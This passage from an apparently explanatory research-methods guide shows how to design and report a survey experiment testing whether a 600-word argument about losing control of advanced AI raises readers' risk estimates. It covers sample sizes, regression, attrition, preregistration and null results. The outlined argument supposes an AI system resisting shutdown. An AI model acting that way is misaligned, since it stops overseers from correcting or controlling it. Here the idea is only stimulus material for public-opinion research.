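| Margalit and Raviv | Expert commentary on AI | Support for AI in government | Moved in the direction of the text | Shift present after days |
| Costello and colleagues | Conversation with an AI model | Belief in a conspiracy theory | About −20% | Undiminished after two months |
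| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Conversation or a written message | Political attitudes | 40 to 50% larger for conversation | 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect left after a month |

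## What would a sound study look like from start to finish?

Suppose the campaign group starts again with a larger budget and one question: does a 600-word argument that advanced AI may escape human control raise readers' estimate of that risk? Before anyone drafts a text, the group writes down the sentence it hopes to publish:

> Reading a 600-word argument that people may lose control of advanced AI raises American adults' estimate of that risk.

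Worry, laws and lasting change are not mentioned in the sentence, so none of them can be the main outcome. The group also decides that a rise of less than two percentage points would not justify the cost of distributing the text. It uses that figure to work out how many participants it needs and, later, to interpret a disappointing result.

### The questions

The main item is the same in every questionnaire:

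> Suppose companies build AI systems much smarter than people. How likely is it that people would permanently lose control of those systems?

Participants type a whole number from 0 to 100% or tick "don't know". The group then asks anyone who ticked "don't know" for a best guess. This gives the group a number from nearly everyone and a count of how many people had no ready opinion. The group must repeat the supposition when it reports the result.

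Two secondary items come after the main one:

| Item | Answer options |
|---|---|
| "Once AI systems are advanced enough, humans may no longer be able to turn them off." | Five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
| "To what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" | Seven, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |

The first is lightly adapted from an item used by Hou and colleagues, and tests whether the same belief changes when measured on a different scale. The second is from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), who asked it of 14,239 people in seven countries and reported the results in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Americans were among the most supportive of regulation, so a ceiling effect could hide some of the change on this item.

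### The texts

Ten writers each turn the same outline into 600 words. The outlined argument has three steps. First, companies train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and cannot fully check what goals the systems end up with. Second, a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Third, a system much smarter than people might succeed. Writers choose their own examples, opening and tone, but may not give a probability, propose a policy or add another argument.

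The control group reads one of ten 600-word articles on subjects such as cheese-making and the history of the bicycle, matched to the AI texts for reading difficulty. An unrelated subject is the right comparison because the claim is about reading the text as a whole. Other kinds of treatment need a different control. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an interactive AI tool that makes distant policy risks feel closer. Its placebo group used the same tool to imagine meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours, so the tool was equally novel to both groups.

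### The timetable

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1, before assignment | Consent, attention questions and tests for AI agents |
| | Pretest: the chances of a pandemic, a nuclear war, a financial crisis and, fourth, loss of control of AI |
| | Age, education, politics and how much the person has read about AI risk |
| Day 1, assignment | A computer picks the AI group or the control group, then one of that group's ten texts |
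| Day 1, after reading | Post-test: the same four questions in the same order, then the two secondary items |
| | One question about the text's main point |
| Day 31 | The same six questions, with no text |

The questions about pandemics, wars and financial crises disguise the subject of the pretest and also act as a check in the post-test. If readers of the AI texts also raise their estimates of how likely a financial crisis is, the texts have probably made them gloomier in general.

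The group invites everyone it assigned to a text back for the follow-up, including people who quit halfway through the first session. Readers of the control texts do not receive the AI argument until the follow-up is over.

### How many people

For a study with only a post-test, the number of people per group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*s*² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With a standard deviation *s* of 25 points and an effect *d* of two points, *n* is 7.84 × 1,250 / 4, or about 2,450. By the precision formulas given earlier, using change scores multiplies this by 2(1 − *r*) and covariate adjustment multiplies it by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between pretest and post-test. If *r* is 0.8, the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.36.

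To allow for 20% attrition, the group divides by 0.8. Allowing for differences between texts takes another step, because ten texts are only a sample of all the ways to write the argument. If the true effects of such texts have a standard deviation of *t*, and the group uses *k* of them, the variance of the estimated average effect under covariate adjustment is:

*t*²/*k* + 2*s*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*

The formula assumes that the unrelated control texts all have about the same effect. For 80% power, this variance can be at most (2/2.8)², or 0.51.

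The largest body of evidence on *t* comes from election advertising. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was roughly half their average effect. For a two-point effect, that suggests a *t* of about one point. These are the numbers of people to recruit per group:

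| Analysis | One text, nobody leaves | One text, 20% attrition | Ten texts, 20% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-test only | 2,450 | 3,070 | 3,810 |
| Change scores | 980 | 1,230 | 1,530 |
| Covariate adjustment | 880 | 1,100 | 1,370 |

The first two columns are enough only for a claim about one particular text. A claim about the argument in general needs more than one text, however many people read each, because with a single text *t*² alone is 1, above the limit of 0.51. Three texts would require about 3,190 people per group, and five would require 1,820. The real power is closer to 70% with five texts, because researchers have to estimate *t* from so few, and about 77% with ten.

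Clifford and Rainey (2025) show in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments* that researchers who ignore this variation can overstate how certain their results are. In their example, based on an experiment about party endorsements, a 95% confidence interval from 1,000 people and a single topic contains the typical effect only 72% of the time. They also defend single-topic studies as a first step. A campaign group that isn't sure its argument can change anyone's mind might reasonably start with its strongest text and a smaller sample.

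The team settles on 1,400 people per group, 2,800 in all. *The As-If Machine* planned for 300 per group, which gives 80% power to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. That would be almost six points on the team's main item.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is the correlation of 0.8. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) collected 464 correlations between patients' first and later answers in 20 clinical trials and found an average of 0.50. The answers were given between a week and two years apart, and the correlations fell as the gap grew, so a higher figure is plausible for a gap of ten minutes. But if *r* were 0.5, a one-text study with 880 people per group would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a two-point effect. A pilot in which 100 people read a control text would be enough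 to check the assumption, since it would measure a correlation of 0.8 to within about 0.07.

The pretest may also shrink the effect. If it shrinks it by 20%, the average that Jordan and colleagues found, a true effect of two points becomes 1.6, and a one-text study needs over 50% more people. The group can't know the reduction in advance, so it should treat 1,400 as a minimum.

The follow-up will be less able to detect an effect than the first post-test. If 80% of people return after a month and the correlation has fallen to 0.6, the study has only about a 60% chance of detecting a two-point effect that hasn't faded. Reliably detecting an effect that had faded to one point would take more than 6,000 returning participants per group, even if the study tested only one text. The researchers therefore plan to publish the follow-up estimate with its interval instead of a conclusion about whether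 the effect lasted.

### The regression and the missing answers

The main analysis is one regression:

*Y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* × *T*ᵢ + *c* × *X*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

*Y*ᵢ is person *i*'s post-test answer to the main item, and *X*ᵢ is their pretest answer. *T*ᵢ is 1 for people who received an AI text and 0 for everyone else. The error *e*ᵢ is the part of *Y*ᵢ that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The estimated effect, *b*, is how much higher post-test answers are on average among people who received an AI text, after adjusting for their pretest answers. Because the texts vary, the researchers let each AI text *j* have its own effect, *b* + *u*ⱼ, where the *u*ⱼ average zero and have standard deviation *t*. The confidence interval for *b* then includes uncertainty from both the sample of people and the sample of texts.

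The group also needs rules for people who stop reading or skip questions. It analyzes everyone according to the text the computer assigned them, whether or not they finished or understood it. If someone skips the main item in the pretest, the group fills in the average pretest answer and adds a variable to the regression that marks the answer as missing. If someone skips it in the post-test, the group leaves that person out of the main analysis and reports how many people it left out for each text.

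The researchers then calculate how unusual the people who left would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose 5% of the AI group leave and the text raises the other 95%'s estimates by an average of two points. For the average effect on the whole group to be zero, the text would have had to lower the leavers' estimates by an average of 38 points, which hardly anyone would believe. If 40% left, an average decrease of only three points would be enough, and the result would be in serious doubt.

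### What the group fixes in advance

A registry entry by Okubo and Wagner (2026), *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, is a good model. They published it on the American Economic Association's registry in August 2026, nine days before their experiment was due to start. About 9,000 members of a Japanese survey panel first estimate how many of every 100 workers have jobs with high exposure to AI. A random half then see a published estimate. Everyone answers questions on redistribution and then estimates the number of exposed workers again. A follow-up survey in early 2027 repeats the questions without showing the published estimate.

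In the entry, Okubo and Wagner name two main outcomes and specify which one will decide the hypothesis. They explain that one item mentions cuts in consumption tax, and the Japanese government announced such a cut in July, so people may now understand the question differently. They wrote this down before they had any data. If they had dropped the item afterwards, readers would have wondered whether the tax cut was the real reason.

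They also took the numbers in their power calculation from 14 earlier rounds of the panel. A person's answer on redistribution in one round explained only 10% of the variation in answers in the next, a correlation of about 0.3. Adjusting for the earlier answer therefore hardly helps. With 4,500 people per group, it lowers the smallest effect they can detect from 5.9% to 5.6% of a standard deviation. They planned for 70% of people to return, just below the lowest return rate the panel had ever had. One secondary outcome is a belief about the number of foreign workers, which the information should not affect. They count "don't know" as missing and will test whether the information changes how often people choose it.

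The information text and the analysis plan stay hidden until the trial ends, so that participants can't find them. Readers can check them afterwards. The control half sees no information screen, so a small part of any effect could come simply from reading an extra screen.

Another entry, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), makes less of its plan public. The study will show 1,500 people a video about AI replacing workers, a video about AI making workers more productive, or a control video on an unrelated piece of economic theory. The entry lists nine unranked primary outcomes and leaves the field for the smallest detectable effect blank. Without a correction, testing nine unrelated outcomes would give a 37% chance of at least one false positive. The analysis plan may well include a correction, but readers can't check until it is released.

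The campaign group's own plan should contain:

- the claim, the exact items and all 20 texts
- the sample size and the date when recruitment stops, whatever the results look like by then
- the tests that exclude people, all of them before assignment
- the regression, the rule for missing answers and the correction for testing two secondary items
- the two-point threshold, and what the group will conclude if the result falls on either side of it

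### Writing up a small positive result

With 5% attrition on the first day, the results might read as follows. The numbers are invented but consistent with the design.

> Of 2,800 American adults, half received one of ten texts arguing that people may lose control of advanced AI, and the other half a text on an unrelated subject. In each group, 95% completed the post-test. Assuming that companies build AI much smarter than people, readers of the AI texts put the chance of permanently losing control of it 2.1 percentage points higher than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.5). A month later, 80% of participants returned, and the difference was 1.0 point (−0.8 to 2.8). The study did not detect a difference in support for regulating AI.

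The group can now publish its sentence, with the supposition added and a note that it measured the rise within minutes. The follow-up result is compatible with both an effect that vanished and one that didn't fade at all. The group also can't say which text worked best, because each had only about 130 readers and the interval around its effect extends almost three points either way.

A study meant to compare several interventions should test them all against a single control group on the same outcomes. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large test of ways to strengthen Americans' trust in climate scientists, uses this design with 20 interventions. Such a study needs enough participants to estimate each intervention's effect precisely.

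### Writing up a null result

The usual mistake is to conclude that an argument doesn't work because the difference was not significant. Lakens (2017) recommends equivalence testing instead. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. They do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside those limits, here −2 and +2 points. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

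Readers of the AI texts put the chance of losing control 0.3 points higher than the control group did (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 1.7). The 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.4, which is within the plan's two-point limits. Texts of this kind therefore raise the average estimate by less than two points, if at all, and the data are evidence against any rise above 1.4 points. Of those who read the AI texts, 84% correctly picked the text's main point from four options.

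With an estimate of exactly zero, this study could have ruled out rises of about 1.1 points or more. A study of one text with 100 people per group might produce the same estimate of 0.3, but its 90% interval would run from about −3.2 to 3.8, so the group running it would have learned almost nothing. In *Making Null Results Credible*, Favero, Belardinelli and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal null result as one with a small standard error.

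Some results will be neither positive nor null, leaving the question unsettled. For example, an estimate of 1.1 points would have a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.5, which includes both zero and two.

A narrow interval can still miss the true effect. *More than Meets the ITT*, a guide to non-significant results in survey experiments, warns that such results have many possible explanations other than the absence of an effect, and that these tend to pull the whole interval towards zero. For instance, the measured effect shrinks when some participants only skim the text. The 84% in the model paragraph makes skimming a less likely explanation, but the group can't learn from it what would happen if people read the text twice or heard the same argument from a friend.

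### A version for a talk

An organiser with one speaker, one evening and no money can still use the separate-sample design and randomise *when* people answer. At the door, helpers hand out envelopes from a shuffled box. Half contain the main item with a request to answer it now, and the other half contain a request to wait until the end. The shuffling is necessary because if the first hundred people answered before the talk and latecomers answered afterwards, the organiser would be comparing punctual people with unpunctual ones.

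At the end of the talk, everyone still present hands in a numbered slip, including people who answered at the start. The organiser can then discard the early answers of anyone who left during the talk, so that both halves consist of people who stayed.

Campbell and Stanley think this design is well worth using when nothing better is feasible. Its main weakness, they say, is that outside events can also change people's opinions. Their example is a publicity campaign for the United Nations in Cincinnati, during which people became less optimistic about getting along with Russia, probably because of the international news. Outside events are a bigger problem for a study of a month-long reading group than for a study of a talk.

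They also describe a variation in which the people who answered beforehand answer again at the end. This needs only a second sheet of paper and gives the organiser a more precise before-and-after comparison for that half of the room. The organiser can also compare the two halves' final answers to see whether having seen the question earlier affected them, though only a large effect would be visible.

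The design needs a large audience. If 180 people came and replied at the same rates as Kestin and Soares's audience, the organiser would have about 64 answers before the talk and 56 after it. The study could then reliably detect only a rise of about 13 points, twice what Kestin and Soares measured at Harvard. Combining the results of ten such talks would make it possible to detect a rise of about four points. Spreading the talks over several months would also make a news story an unlikely explanation for the result.

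### A version for a course

For a course or workshop, a waiting list can supply the control group. The organiser accepts everyone who applies, draws lots to decide who starts now and who starts in ten weeks, and gives both groups the same questionnaire at the start and end of the first course. Everyone gets to take the course, and the people who wait are as interested in AI as those who start first.

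*Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured attitudes before and after an online course and found that participants became more positive about AI. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished. Comparing participants with people on a waiting list would help separate the effect of such a course from that of ten weeks of news and chatbot use, but the study would have to follow up everyone who registered, including those who dropped out. If the course changed the answers of those who finished by ten points and had no effect on the others, the average change among everyone offered a place would be about five points. With 343 people and a correlation of 0.6 between the before and after answers, the study could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about six points.

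Teachers who can't split a class can randomise whole classes or schools. *Promoting Middle School Students’ Ethical Awareness of AI* describes a trial of this kind with 1,500 pupils in China. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and talk to each other, so each extra pupil adds less information than one randomised individually. With *m* pupils per class and a correlation of *ρ* between classmates' answers, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For classes of 40 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so 1,500 pupils give about as much precision as 510 randomised individually.

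| Version | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Online experiment with ten texts | Whether texts making this argument raise the estimates of paid readers within minutes | Which text is best, whether readers will act, or how much of the rise comes from guessing the researchers' hopes |
| Talk with random timing of answers | Whether the audience's average answer was higher after the talk | Which people changed, whether they were pleasing the speaker, or how the public would react |
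| Course with a waiting list | Whether the offer of a place changed applicants' answers by the end of the first course | Which part of the course mattered, or how long the effect lasts once the second group has started |
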